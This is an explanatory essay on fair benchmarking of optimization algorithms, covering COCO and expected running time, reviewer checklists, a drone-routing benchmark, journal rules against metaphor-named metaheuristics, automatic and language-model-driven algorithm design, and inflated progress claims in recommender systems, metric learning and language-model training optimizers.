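The Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB) workshop, first held in 2009, added many versions of each function. "Black-box" means that a program can evaluate any candidate solution but has no access to the formula. The main BBOB suite has 24 functions, each with numbered versions, called instances, that have different shifts, rotations and lowest values. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes the software platform for these tests, which typically uses 5 to 15 instances of each function. Runs on different instances are treated as repetitions of the same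 experiment, so a program can't get a good score just because the solution is in a convenient place.

COCO also records every run in a standard format and draws the same graphs for every algorithm. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017), the platform held results for 129 algorithms from the workshops of 2009 to 2015. The inventor of a new method can therefore compare it with strong competitors without reimplementing them, which removes one excuse for choosing weak ones.

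### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

In fixed-budget scoring, every program gets the same number of function evaluations, and the experimenter compares their final errors. The CEC competitions generally do this. In fixed-target scoring, the experimenter chooses a target error, such as 0.01, and counts the evaluations each program needs to reach it.

*COCO: Performance Assessment* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) argues for fixed targets, because "ten times faster" has a clear meaning and "an error ten times smaller" usually doesn't. Suppose the lowest possible value is 0 and two programs finish at 0.01 and 0.04, so one error is a quarter of the other. If the designer had used the square root of the objective, the errors would have been 0.1 and 0.2, and one would be half the other. But evolution strategies and many other methods use only the ranking of solutions, so they would have tried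 the same solutions in both cases and needed the same number of evaluations to reach each one.

Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, agree that fixed targets are easier to interpret, but also see a use for fixed budgets. An engineer who can run only 200 crash simulations wants to know which program finds the best design within that limit. With fixed targets, researchers must also decide how to treat runs that never reach the target.

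### Expected running time

Expected running time answers that question by assuming that the user restarts the program until it succeeds. To estimate it, the experimenter adds up the evaluations from all runs, including the failures, and divides by the number of successes. If 10 runs use 60,000 evaluations in total and reach the target 6 times, the expected running time is 60,000 / 6 = 10,000 evaluations.

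Suppose the six successful runs took 4,000 evaluations each and the four failed runs stopped after 9,000 each. The success rate p is 0.6, so a user can expect (1 − p)/p, or about 0.67, failed runs before a success. The expected cost is

4,000 + (0.4/0.6) × 9,000 = 10,000

Averaging only the successful runs would give 4,000 evaluations. The program would then look twice as fast as one that always succeeds after 8,000, although a user would on average get a solution sooner from the second.

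Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues call this measure the "gold standard" for continuous problems with one objective. Hansen and colleagues themselves describe its weaknesses. The result depends on how long failed runs continue before stopping. If the four failed runs had stopped after 3,000 evaluations, the estimate would have been 6,000. Experimenters can't calculate the measure if no run succeeds, and a few successes are weak evidence, since 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none in 15.

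A single target can also favour a program that finds a rough solution quickly and then makes little progress. COCO therefore uses many targets and plots a runtime distribution, which shows the share of targets a program has reached after a given number of evaluations. In one of Hansen and colleagues' examples, a program that picked solutions at random tried to minimize the five-variable Sphere function on 15 instances, each with 51 targets ranging from an error of 100 down to 10⁻⁸. It reached almost 20 per cent of the targets within 5,000 evaluations. A program that reached the same share within 500 would be ten times faster up to that point.

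### IOHprofiler and the question of why

*IOHprofiler* (Doerr, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the COCO software to discrete problems, where the variables are whole numbers, and added a way to track an algorithm's settings during a run. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) describes a later version that made it easier to add new test functions. The project now has one module that runs experiments and keeps detailed logs (*IOHexperimenter*; de Nobel, Ye and colleagues, 2021) and another that analyses the results (*IOHanalyzer*; Wang, Vermetten and colleagues, 2020). With the analysis module, users can switch between fixed budgets and fixed targets and plot the settings beside the quality of the solutions.

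For an evolution strategy, such a plot might show that progress stopped just after the step size became very small, which a table of final scores would not show. The small step size might then explain the result, but the researcher would still have to test this, for instance by rerunning the program with the step size kept larger.

### Checks for a reviewer

The guide by Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues grew out of a 2019 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany and covers eight topics, from the goals of a study to its reproducibility. LaTorre and colleagues give four guidelines and address them to reviewers and editors as well as inventors. Between them, the two groups recommend these checks:

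| Check | What the paper should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | A standard suite that fits the claims, with shifted and preferably rotated functions | Functions that the inventor picked without giving a reason |
| Competitors | The best methods known for these problems, and the method that the new one modifies | Only classic algorithms or close relatives |
| Tuning | Similar effort for every algorithm | Only the new algorithm has settings chosen for this test |
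| Statistics | Repeated runs, a suitable test and a correction for several comparisons | Only average scores |
| Ablation | Results with each new part removed | A complicated method tested only as a whole |
| Code | The program, its settings and its random seeds | A description that leaves out parts or settings |

An algorithm's fame is a poor guide to how strong a competitor it is in a benchmark. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues suggest that some "well-established" algorithms may have so many citations just because they are easy to beat.

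LaTorre and colleagues would ideally tune every algorithm, but concede that this may take too much computation. They think a standard suite reduces the problem, because all the published results come from the same experimental conditions. This is a reasonable compromise, though it still favours inventors who spent more time adjusting their algorithms to the suite.

The statistical check includes a correction for multiple comparisons, which many inventors leave out. If an inventor compares a new algorithm with three equally good ones, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false win, the chance of at least one false win can be about 14 per cent. LaTorre and colleagues demonstrate Holm's correction on SHADE-ILS, their own algorithm for large problems. Three comparisons gave p-values of 0.0015, 0.0084 and 0.048, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the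 algorithms were equally good. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one, which gives about 0.0046, 0.017 and 0.048. All three remain below 0.05.

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, since even a tiny advantage becomes significant with enough runs. Hansen and colleagues complain that benchmark papers often fill pages with numbers but don't show how much better one algorithm is than another.

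Ablation is the check closest to what Hooker wanted. LaTorre and colleagues give the example of L-SHADE-EpSin, one of the best algorithms in the 2016 CEC competition. Its inventors had built it by adding several parts to L-SHADE. A later analysis found that only one addition made a significant difference, a rule that started one setting at 0.5 during the first half of the search. The added local searches gave no significant improvement and introduced a bias towards zero. The competition had correctly identified a strong algorithm, but most of the additions were unnecessary.

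### Competition winners on a drone problem

The standard suites consist mostly of artificial functions, so good scores on them might not carry over to practical problems. *Benchmarking global optimization techniques for unmanned aerial vehicle path planning* (Shehadeh and Kůdela, 2025) tested this with drone routes. A program had to place 5, 10, 15 or 20 points between a start and a goal. Each point has three coordinates, so the problems had 15 to 60 variables. The objective combined route length with penalties for obstacles, unsuitable altitudes and sharp turns.

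Shehadeh and Kůdela generated 5,000 landscapes, picked 28 and used each with 15 and with 30 obstacles, which gave 56 problems. They compared 12 methods with budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 evaluations per variable, and stopped runs with the largest budget after three hours. Six of the methods had done well in CEC competitions. The others included basic differential evolution, two particle swarm methods and the Nelder–Mead method, a local search from the 1960s.

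One of the six competition methods had the best average rank in all 12 combinations of route size and budget. Tuning to the CEC functions is unlikely to explain this, because Shehadeh and Kůdela also measured 24 features of the problems and found that the drone problems differed greatly from the CEC and BBOB functions. For this application, at least, the competitions had identified useful methods.

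Three of the six have metaphors in their names. One is the effective butterfly optimizer, and the other two, AGSK and APGSK, are based on the gaining-sharing knowledge algorithm. The butterfly optimizer also uses techniques from L-SHADE, so its success, again, may not be due to the metaphor. Shehadeh and Kůdela left out the grey wolf optimizer and similar methods because they thought nobody should consider them. Their experiment therefore compares mostly strong methods and can't show how the excluded ones would have performed.

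The order among the leading methods depended heavily on the budget. These are the average ranks of some of the methods on routes with 20 points, where 1 is the best possible and 12 the worst:

| Method | 1,000 evaluations per variable | 10,000 | Up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA4eig, winner in 2022 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| L-SHADE, winner in 2014 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Butterfly optimizer, winner in 2017 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
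| APGSK, fourth in 2021 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Basic particle swarm | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Basic differential evolution | 8.7 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Nelder–Mead | 12.0 | 11.9 | 12.0 |

APGSK rose from seventh of the 12 methods at the smallest budget to first at the largest. Route size mattered as much. At the largest budget, the butterfly optimizer came second on routes with 20 points and last on routes with 5. On the 5-point routes, basic differential evolution came third and was not significantly worse than the winner, so an old method can still be good enough for a small problem with plenty of computing time.

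The choice of measure could also change the winner. On routes with 15 points and the largest budget, a hybrid called ELSHADE found the best route on 18 of the 56 problems, more than any other method. But on average its routes scored 92 per cent worse than the best ones found, probably because some of them hit obstacles, which carry a very large penalty. APGSK won on only 15 problems, but its routes scored just 2 per cent worse on average, so an engineer who wants to avoid losing the drone would choose APGSK.

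### What a better contest can't settle

Rankings change with the problems as well as with the budget, the number of variables and the measure, so even a fair contest can't identify the best algorithm in general. LaTorre and colleagues cite one comparison in which the artificial bee colony did worst of four algorithms on classic test functions, and another in which it did best on a different problem. Using results from the 2009 BBOB workshop, Hansen and colleagues assembled an imaginary algorithm by picking the fastest entry for each function and target. It was two to three times faster than the best real ones. Nobody could use it, because an engineer doesn't know in advance which entry will be fastest, but it shows how much there is to gain from matching methods to problems.

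Researchers can also tune their algorithms to a standard suite. New instances shift and rotate the 24 BBOB functions but keep the same basic shapes, and the formulas are public. The organizers of another contest, the Black-Box Optimization Competition, tried to prevent this by hiding their problems, although their evaluation code had become available by 2019. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend updating suites regularly. However, every change makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and comparisons over many years are one of the main benefits of a platform like COCO.

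Artificial functions may also reward the wrong abilities. In the COCO papers, Hansen and colleagues avoid regularities that an algorithm could exploit, but admit that nobody knows which regularities are common in practice. If an engineer's variables are independent, a program that adjusts them one at a time may be an excellent choice, and a rotated function would make it look poor. Hansen also developed covariance matrix adaptation, which copes with rotation unusually well, so he is not a neutral judge of how much rotation should count.

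More realistic tests would help, but Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues think there are far fewer of them than practical problems to solve. Even the drone benchmark uses artificial landscapes. It checks altitude only at the chosen points, so a route with a good score could go through a hill between two of them.

The most basic limit is that nobody has to use the new tests. LaTorre and colleagues point out that if inventors choose their own test functions, readers usually have no independent results for comparison and must rely on the inventors' own runs of the competing algorithms. Campelo and Aranha accept that the field's methods have improved, but say that most papers on metaphor-based algorithms still have the faults that Hooker and others described in the 1990s. Shehadeh and Kůdela found several drone-planning papers that built on the same earlier model, some using variants of the grey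 wolf or beluga whale algorithms. All of them reused the test problems from the original paper.

Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues suggest that minimum standards have not become normal everywhere because good experiments are complicated, especially the statistics, and because researchers have lacked practical examples to follow. Better guides and software can help people who make honest mistakes, but they do little to stop an inventor from testing a new algorithm on the older functions knowing it will look better there, unless a reviewer or editor insists on different ones.

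## Journal rules, the 2021 open letter and automatic algorithm design

A few journals set rules for metaphor-based papers. The *Journal of Heuristics* issued a policy in 2015, *Swarm Intelligence* published instructions by Dorigo in 2016, and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization* had a similar rule in its author guidelines by March 2021. In November 2021, more than 90 researchers asked every other editor in the field to do the same, in an open letter that *Swarm Intelligence* published online.

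### The letter's four conditions

Sörensen, Campelo, Aranha, Dorigo and Stützle were among the letter's lead authors. The other signers included Glover, who coined the word "metaheuristic", and Hansen, who developed covariance matrix adaptation. They didn't ask for a ban on metaphors. Under their proposed rule, a journal would reject a "novel" metaphor-based method unless its inventors

1. describe it in standard optimization terms,
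2. show that it brings useful new concepts to the field,
3. give a sound scientific reason for using the metaphor, and
4. compare it fairly with the best current methods, using the best current benchmarking practices.

The first two conditions would have changed the history of harmony search. A reviewer who reads "solution" instead of "harmony" can recognize an evolution strategy, and an inventor who has to show that a concept is new must first search the older literature.

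The third condition is harder to justify. Kennedy and Eberhart's particle swarm ran slightly faster once it no longer looked like a flock, so an accurate metaphor doesn't indicate a good algorithm. The fourth condition should apply to every paper on a new optimizer. As written, the rule wouldn't cover the Runge Kutta optimizer, which has a strong centre bias even though its inventors condemned metaphors.

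### A 2026 paper measured against the conditions

*Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (April 2026) is a useful test because its author, Eren Unlu, clearly knows the criticism. In a cell, motor proteins pull DNA into growing loops until they meet a barrier. Unlu's method borrows the idea of a line with partly open barriers. It records which variables tend to change together in successful steps, then arranges all 96 variables in a line so that those variables are neighbours. It grows intervals along the line and changes only the variables inside one interval at a time. Barriers make an interval more likely to stop growing at some points than others, and the method adjusts them during the search.

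Unlu meets the first condition by explaining all this in standard terms. On the third condition, Unlu says the biology inspired the design but is not evidence that the design works.

The ablations address the second condition. One test function had twelve groups of eight interacting variables, scattered at random among the 96. With 10,000 evaluations, the full method's median error was about 310. It rose to about 710 with a random order instead of the learned one, and to about 2,000 with fixed intervals instead of adjustable barriers. With 50,000 evaluations, however, the median error was about 80 with fixed intervals and about 200 with the full method. On another function, where each variable interacts with its neighbours in a chain, the errors were about 3.5 with fixed intervals and 22 with the full method. Unlu suspects that the method sets its barriers early, from poor information, and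 doesn't relax them enough later. The learned order therefore looks like a real contribution, but it looks as if the adjustable barriers should be improved or removed.

The fourth condition is only partly met. Unlu compared the method with a strong version of differential evolution and an established way of grouping variables, but designed all six test functions and tested only one problem size. A third competitor, a simplified version of covariance matrix adaptation, crashed in all 180 runs and dropped out of the comparison. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept this paper, so an editor who adopts the rule still has to rely on judgement.

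### Did the rules work?

In 2026 Camacho-Villalón and two colleagues wrote that the open letter had not been enough to reverse the trend. All three had been among the letter's lead authors, so they had no obvious motive to understate its success. But they don't name any journal that adopted the rule after 2021. The total number of new algorithms would stay about the same whether the rule failed where editors applied it or hardly any editors applied it, so the continuing trend doesn't show which happened.

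Inventors can also take their papers to journals outside optimization. The letter's signers had already noted in 2021 that, as optimization journals became stricter, inventors were turning to journals on the subject of the metaphor. An algorithm based on the mating of bats, for example, might go to a journal on bats. Editors usually saw that such a paper was out of place, but some papers got through, such as when the reviewers came from the inventors' own circle.

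The many Bestiary algorithms in engineering journals are only weak evidence that the optimization journals' new rules displaced papers there, because engineers may have published there all along. If the rules did displace papers, the share of such papers in application journals should have grown after the rules changed.

To find out, someone would need a list of journals with the date on which each adopted a rule, and the number of metaphor-named methods each published per year before and after. These are the main possibilities:

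| Journals with a rule | Other journals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new methods | No change | The rule works, but too few journals have it |
| Fewer new methods | A matching increase | Inventors submit their papers elsewhere |
| No change | No change | Editors don't enforce the rule, or it is too easy to satisfy |

The overall number of new metaheuristics can't distinguish these cases. The survey by Dokeroglu and colleagues covers about 26 a year. Suppose journals with a rule would otherwise have published three of those 26. Perfect enforcement would then reduce the total to 23, a drop that could easily be ordinary year-to-year variation. If those three appeared in other journals instead, the total would not change.

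Journals could also record which papers they reject under the rule, so that researchers could check where those papers appear later. Researchers could test the new methods for flaws such as centre bias. Otherwise, the rule would look successful if inventors stopped using animal names but ran experiments as weak as before.

### Components, templates and a search tool

Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors no longer rely mainly on editors. They want to make it unnecessary to invent algorithms by hand, with or without a metaphor. Their alternative, automatic design, treats choosing an algorithm as an optimization problem. A software framework supplies components, such as different ways to combine solutions or set the step size. A template defines which combinations are allowed, and a configuration tool searches the allowed combinations.

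One such tool is irace, which Ma and colleagues used to tune their 15 algorithms. It can also choose an algorithm's components, because the choice of recombination rule, for example, can be treated as another setting. *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (2023) lists work that used irace with templates for ant colony optimization, simulated annealing, particle swarms and the artificial bee colony.

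The tool saves time by racing candidates against each other. Suppose irace has generated four designs, A to D, and has run each on the same five test problems. It ranks them on each problem, with 1 for the best:

| Problem | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of ranks | 7 | 9 | 14 | 20 |

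If the designs were equally good, each sum would be close to 12.5. The Friedman test measures how far the sums are from this. For n problems, k designs and rank sums R₁ to Rₖ, the statistic is

12 / (nk(k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + Rₖ²) − 3n(k + 1)

Here the test statistic is 0.12 × 726 − 75 = 12.12. If the four designs were equally good, it would exceed 7.81 only about 5 per cent of the time, so at least one design is probably worse than the others. Comparing each design with the leader, A, then eliminates C and D, whose sums are 7 and 13 higher than A's. B's sum is only 2 higher, so B stays in the race.

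On the next test problems, irace runs only A and B, so it spends no more time on the two losing designs. When the race ends, irace generates new designs, most of them similar to the survivors, and starts another race. It repeats this until the computing budget runs out.

### What automatic design achieved in METAFOR

In *METAFOR*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2025) applied this approach to three families: particle swarms, differential evolution and the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Their framework has more than a hundred components and 104 settings. A design can use components from one or more families and add a local search. They used irace to create 14 algorithms and compared them with one default version from each family. Each algorithm ran 50 times on each of 50 test functions, which included shifted, rotated and composite ones.

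With 50 variables, automatic design improved the two weaker families, differential evolution and particle swarms. Among the 15 algorithms compared, default differential evolution had an average rank of 14.6, and its best automatically designed version had 9.0. For particle swarms, the ranks were 13.4 and 10.0. A hybrid that ran CMA-ES first and then a particle swarm had the best average rank, 5.5.

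But the hybrid was not significantly better than default CMA-ES, which irace had not modified. That default was IPOP-CMA-ES, the method that won the 2005 competition, and it had the best average rank on the composite functions, the most complicated in the set. CMA-ES benefits on these functions from learning how the variables interact, but the versions that irace designed used a faster calculation that treats the variables as independent. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues think their time limit led to this choice, because it stopped slower designs before they had used all their evaluations. An automatic tool selects whatever does well under the test conditions, including those that the researchers set only for convenience.

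On larger problems, with 100 variables, the default fell behind all six two-family hybrids and both automatically designed versions of CMA-ES. A search through all 104 settings produced the algorithm with the best average rank, 5.53, on the 40 functions available at that size. The best two-family hybrid had 5.58, and the difference was not significant. The additional choices therefore brought little benefit, even though the larger search used 50,000 test runs and the smaller one 30,000.

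Stützle also helped develop irace, so the critics are recommending their own tools. But they report plainly that a 20-year-old method performed about as well as their best designs on problems with 50 variables.

Automatic design could reduce redundancy even when it doesn't improve performance. Each of the 14 algorithms is described without a metaphor, as a list of between 10 and 32 settings in standard terms. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also included an option that makes particles ignore their own best positions, so that users could reproduce some of the metaphor-named methods that seem to be based on particle swarms, such as the grey wolf optimizer, and test them alongside other designs. If a "new" algorithm is a combination of settings that the framework already offers, researchers can see that it isn't new without a formal proof.

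The approach can only use components that experts have chosen and programmed in advance. In *LLaMEA*, van Stein and Bäck (2024) object to this limit and propose having a language model write the whole program instead.

### LLaMEA's loop

Many researchers now use language models in this way. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) describes the change. An ordinary metaheuristic alters a candidate by a rule that somebody wrote, such as "swap two stops", whereas in the newer methods a language model receives a description of the candidate and writes an altered one. The output may be invalid, so a checking program has to read it, attempt a limited number of repairs and discard whatever still doesn't work.

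In LLaMEA each candidate is itself an optimizer, written in Python:

1. A prompt asks the model for a "novel" metaheuristic. It includes the code of a simple random search as an example, and the model replies with a name and a program.
2. The system runs the program on the 24 BBOB functions with five variables, nine times each and with 10,000 evaluations per run.
3. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 that rewards good solutions found early as well as a good final result. A program that crashes gets 0.
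4. A new prompt gives the model the names and scores of all earlier attempts, the full code of one of them, and any error messages. It asks the model to "either refine or redesign" the algorithm.
5. The system returns to step 2, and stops after 100 programs.

The code in step 4 can come from the best program so far or the latest one. Van Stein and Bäck call these versions (1+1) and (1,1), using the notation for evolution strategies. The loop is an evolution strategy in which a language model makes the random changes.

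van Stein and Bäck used three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. Across all their experiments, the models wrote 4,500 programs, of which 843 failed to run. Testing them took almost ten billion function evaluations. With GPT-4, the loop produced better optimizers than asking the same model 100 times without feedback, so the testing and revising did contribute something.

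### How good were the machine-written optimizers?

van Stein and Bäck then tested the best programs again, with 25 runs per function. These are some of the scores for five variables:

| Optimizer | Score |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES, tuned for this benchmark | 0.742 |
| "ERADS_QuantumFluxUltraRefined", by a language model | 0.733 |
| CMA-ES, default settings | 0.703 |
| "AdaptiveHybridCMAESDE", by a language model | 0.697 |
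| Differential evolution, default settings | 0.628 |

One machine-written optimizer beat default CMA-ES, and seven more beat differential evolution. In 2026 Camacho-Villalón and colleagues cited LLaMEA with approval for outperforming the state of the art. But LLaMEA had selected its programs on these same 24 functions, and nobody had tuned the default methods to them. The tuned CMA-ES is a fairer comparison because it was the best of more than 52,000 variants on this benchmark, and it slightly outperformed the best LLaMEA program.

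The winning program also did poorly with 10 and 20 variables, where default CMA-ES was clearly the best after 10,000 evaluations. The tuned CMA-ES also fell behind the default. Van Stein and Bäck say they wanted to show only that a model can write a better optimizer for one specific setting. That is a reasonable aim, but an engineer with a 20-variable problem would have to run the loop again on suitable test problems.

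### What "quantum flux" turned out to be

When van Stein and Bäck read the code of the winning program, they found nothing to justify "quantum flux" in its name. They describe the program as very similar to standard differential evolution. It creates a new solution v from three randomly chosen solutions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the best one so far, b:

v = x₁ + F(b − x₁) + F(x₂ − x₃) + 0.3Fm

Everything before the last term is a known variant of differential evolution. F rises from 0.55 to 0.85 during the run. The new part is m, a running average of recent moves that led to a new best solution. If x₁ = 4, b = 1, x₂ = 3, x₃ = 5, F = 0.6 and m = −1, the known part gives 4 − 1.8 − 1.2 = 1, and the last term lowers this to 0.82.

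Van Stein and Bäck know of no earlier publication that uses a memory this way. It could count as a contribution by Sörensen's standard if it helps. Setting the factor 0.3 to zero and rerunning the program would show how much the memory matters. But the general idea is not new, because a particle swarm's velocity also carries earlier moves forward.

When prompted for something novel, the model returned a small variant of an old method with an impressive name. This repeated the history of metaphor-named algorithms on a small scale. Other programs had names such as "EnhancedFireworkAlgorithmWithLocalSearch". The models had learned both the methods and the vocabulary from existing code and papers. However, van Stein and Bäck found that the names almost always described the code correctly, unlike the name of the bat algorithm.

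### Fewer redundant methods, or more of them?

Later studies also found that language models mostly reused existing ideas. *FrontierCO* (2025) examined the programs that models wrote for practical problems such as routing. Most were based on simulated annealing or on large neighbourhood search, which repeatedly changes a large part of a solution. The researchers could match every algorithm to a known one. They tested models from early 2025, so the result doesn't show what current ones can invent. The programs were often effective, and an engineer who needs good routes has no reason to care whether the method is new.

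A language model can also improve an existing algorithm without adding to the list of named ones. In *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (2025), researchers gave five language models the code of established optimizers and asked for better versions. For ant colony optimization, three models' versions significantly beat the original on all but one test problem. Not every attempt succeeded, and for simulated annealing, Claude's version was clearly the weakest.

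The instructions could also discourage unnecessary parts. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of LLaMEA on ten functions and scored the final programs on shifted and rotated copies of those functions that the loop had not used. The best version kept only its best program so far and used two prompts, one to refine and simplify that program and one to write something different from all earlier attempts. The experiment can't show how much the request to simplify contributed, because no other version combined the same selection rule with just one of these prompts.

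In *From Performance to Understanding*, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) concede that algorithm-design systems like theirs rarely show which components are responsible for a good result, and that even modern benchmarking often omits ablations. They propose a cycle in which a model writes algorithms, automatic tests measure what each component contributes on each type of problem, and the results go into the next prompt. This is still a plan, and the available tools cover only parts of it.

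Whether language models reduce or increase redundancy depends mostly on what people do with the programs. A delivery company that generates a routing method for its own vans doesn't need to name or publish it. But a researcher who needs another publication can now get a working program and a striking name within minutes, and neither LLaMEA nor irace changes the reward for publishing it.

The difference in speed is already large. The critics' list of 15 unoriginal algorithms represents 16 years of work. Language models wrote 4,500 optimizers for the first LLaMEA paper alone, of which van Stein and Bäck analysed one in detail.

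## The same faults in machine learning, without the metaphors

Machine learning researchers mostly give their methods technical names, yet in several areas, much of the published progress disappeared when researchers repeated the comparisons with well-tuned baselines. This suggests that metaphors did not cause the trouble in metaheuristics.

### Neural recommenders, 2015 to 2018

A recommender system uses the past choices of a person and of others to predict which films or articles that person will like. By 2019, neural networks were starting to dominate research on these systems. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) tested whether the neural networks worked better than older methods.

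Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors searched four leading conference series for papers from 2015 to 2018 that used neural networks to rank recommendations, and found 18. If the code or data weren't public, they wrote to the researchers and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only seven papers. They reran those experiments with the inventors' settings for the same data, and added simple methods for comparison. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. Others, called nearest-neighbour methods, look for similar users or items. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method.

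In six of the seven cases, simple methods often beat the neural one. One test measured how often a system's first five suggestions included an item the user had actually chosen. A neural method called CMN succeeded 42 per cent of the time, while recommending the most popular items succeeded 54 per cent. The seventh neural method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple ones by 10 to 20 per cent, but it beat a well-tuned linear method from 2011 by at most 5 per cent, and on some measures not at all.

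The method SpectralCF owed its success to a faulty test. On the film ratings its inventors shared, it found 50 per cent more of the relevant films than the best simple method. The paper described a random split, but the popularity of the films in the test data didn't match what a random split would produce. With a properly random split, SpectralCF found 18 per cent of the relevant films, no more than a list of the most popular films did, and a nearest-neighbour method found 29 per cent.

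Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress" and mainly blame the choice and tuning of baselines. Researchers often compared new neural methods with earlier neural methods, which had never beaten strong simple ones. Inventors of mammal algorithms similarly compared them with other mammal algorithms. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, also found that simple methods could outperform most neural ones, in this case 11 of the 12 that were reproducible.

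### Metric learning, 2006 to 2019

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, so that a shop's search engine can, for instance, find pictures of the same product. Researchers compete mainly over the loss, a formula that measures how bad the current placement is and that the network is trained to reduce. The contrastive loss, from 2006, is computed from pairs of images. In a simple version, it adds the distance between two images of the same class to the amount by which two images of different classes are closer than 1. If the same-class images are 0.3 apart and the different-class images are 0.6 apart, the loss is 0.3 + (1 − 0.6) = 0.7.

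Many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, an older method. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low scores for the contrastive loss to a 2016 paper. That paper's program used half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, the group of images that the network processes at once. For a batch of 32 images, that is only 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later researchers kept citing the low scores and didn't rerun the older method.

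Some researchers had changed the network as well as the loss. A widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network was already 49 per cent accurate on pictures of birds, compared with 41 per cent for the older one. In most papers, the researchers had no separate data for choosing settings, so they chose settings by looking at the test results.

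Musgrave and his co-authors compared 13 losses, one of them also with an added rule for choosing training pairs. They gave every loss the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on separate data, and averaged ten final runs. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, in per cent:

| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
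| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2018 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss scored highest on birds. The newer losses improved on it by up to four points on cars and three on products, but none came close to doubling its accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues also note that one of the losses had three names: N-Pairs, InfoNCE and NT-Xent. Technical terms can evidently hide the fact that two methods are the same, just as musical terms can.

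### Faster training for language models

The networks in those two studies are now obsolete, but the same problem has turned up in the training of language models. Training uses an optimizer, a rule that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learns) to reduce its error. Unlike most metaheuristics, this optimizer uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The usual choice, AdamW, scales each weight's step according to the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

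*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) lists more than a hundred optimizers for neural networks. The researchers tested 15 of them on eight problems, in 53,760 runs, and found that none was clearly best. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as tuning one. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers".

Researchers kept inventing optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists recent ones whose inventors claimed to train language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Twice as fast means reaching the same error with half the text. The team compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time on the smaller models until no change helped, then used those results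 to predict the best settings for the largest model.

Many earlier papers had used a recipe for AdamW with too low a learning rate, the setting that controls the overall step size. Correcting this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed without being any better. These are some of the claims and what remained of them:

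| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of any significance below 500 million weights |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 on medium models, about 1.1 on the largest |
| Muon | 1.3 to 2 | About 1.3 on small models, 1.1 on the largest |

SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to the new result, which supports the idea that weak baselines caused most of the exaggeration. Still, a 1.1-fold speed-up saves about 9 per cent of the training text, which is useful on an expensive run if the optimizer's extra calculations don't cancel out the saving.

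Careful comparisons can also produce different rankings. According to Wen and colleagues, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, above Muon. They think this was largely because that paper's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches of text.

### What remained in 2026

Wen and his co-authors had also fitted a trend to their results and predicted from it that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested much larger models at NVIDIA, with up to 72 billion weights, and the new optimizers still did better than AdamW, especially with very large batches. However, the NVIDIA team used a formula to transfer learning rates from one optimizer to another and didn't tune each separately, so AdamW may have had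 a disadvantage. The largest model also did better on coding tests with Muon than with AdamW (an average of 63 per cent against 59) but worse on mathematics (81 against 84).

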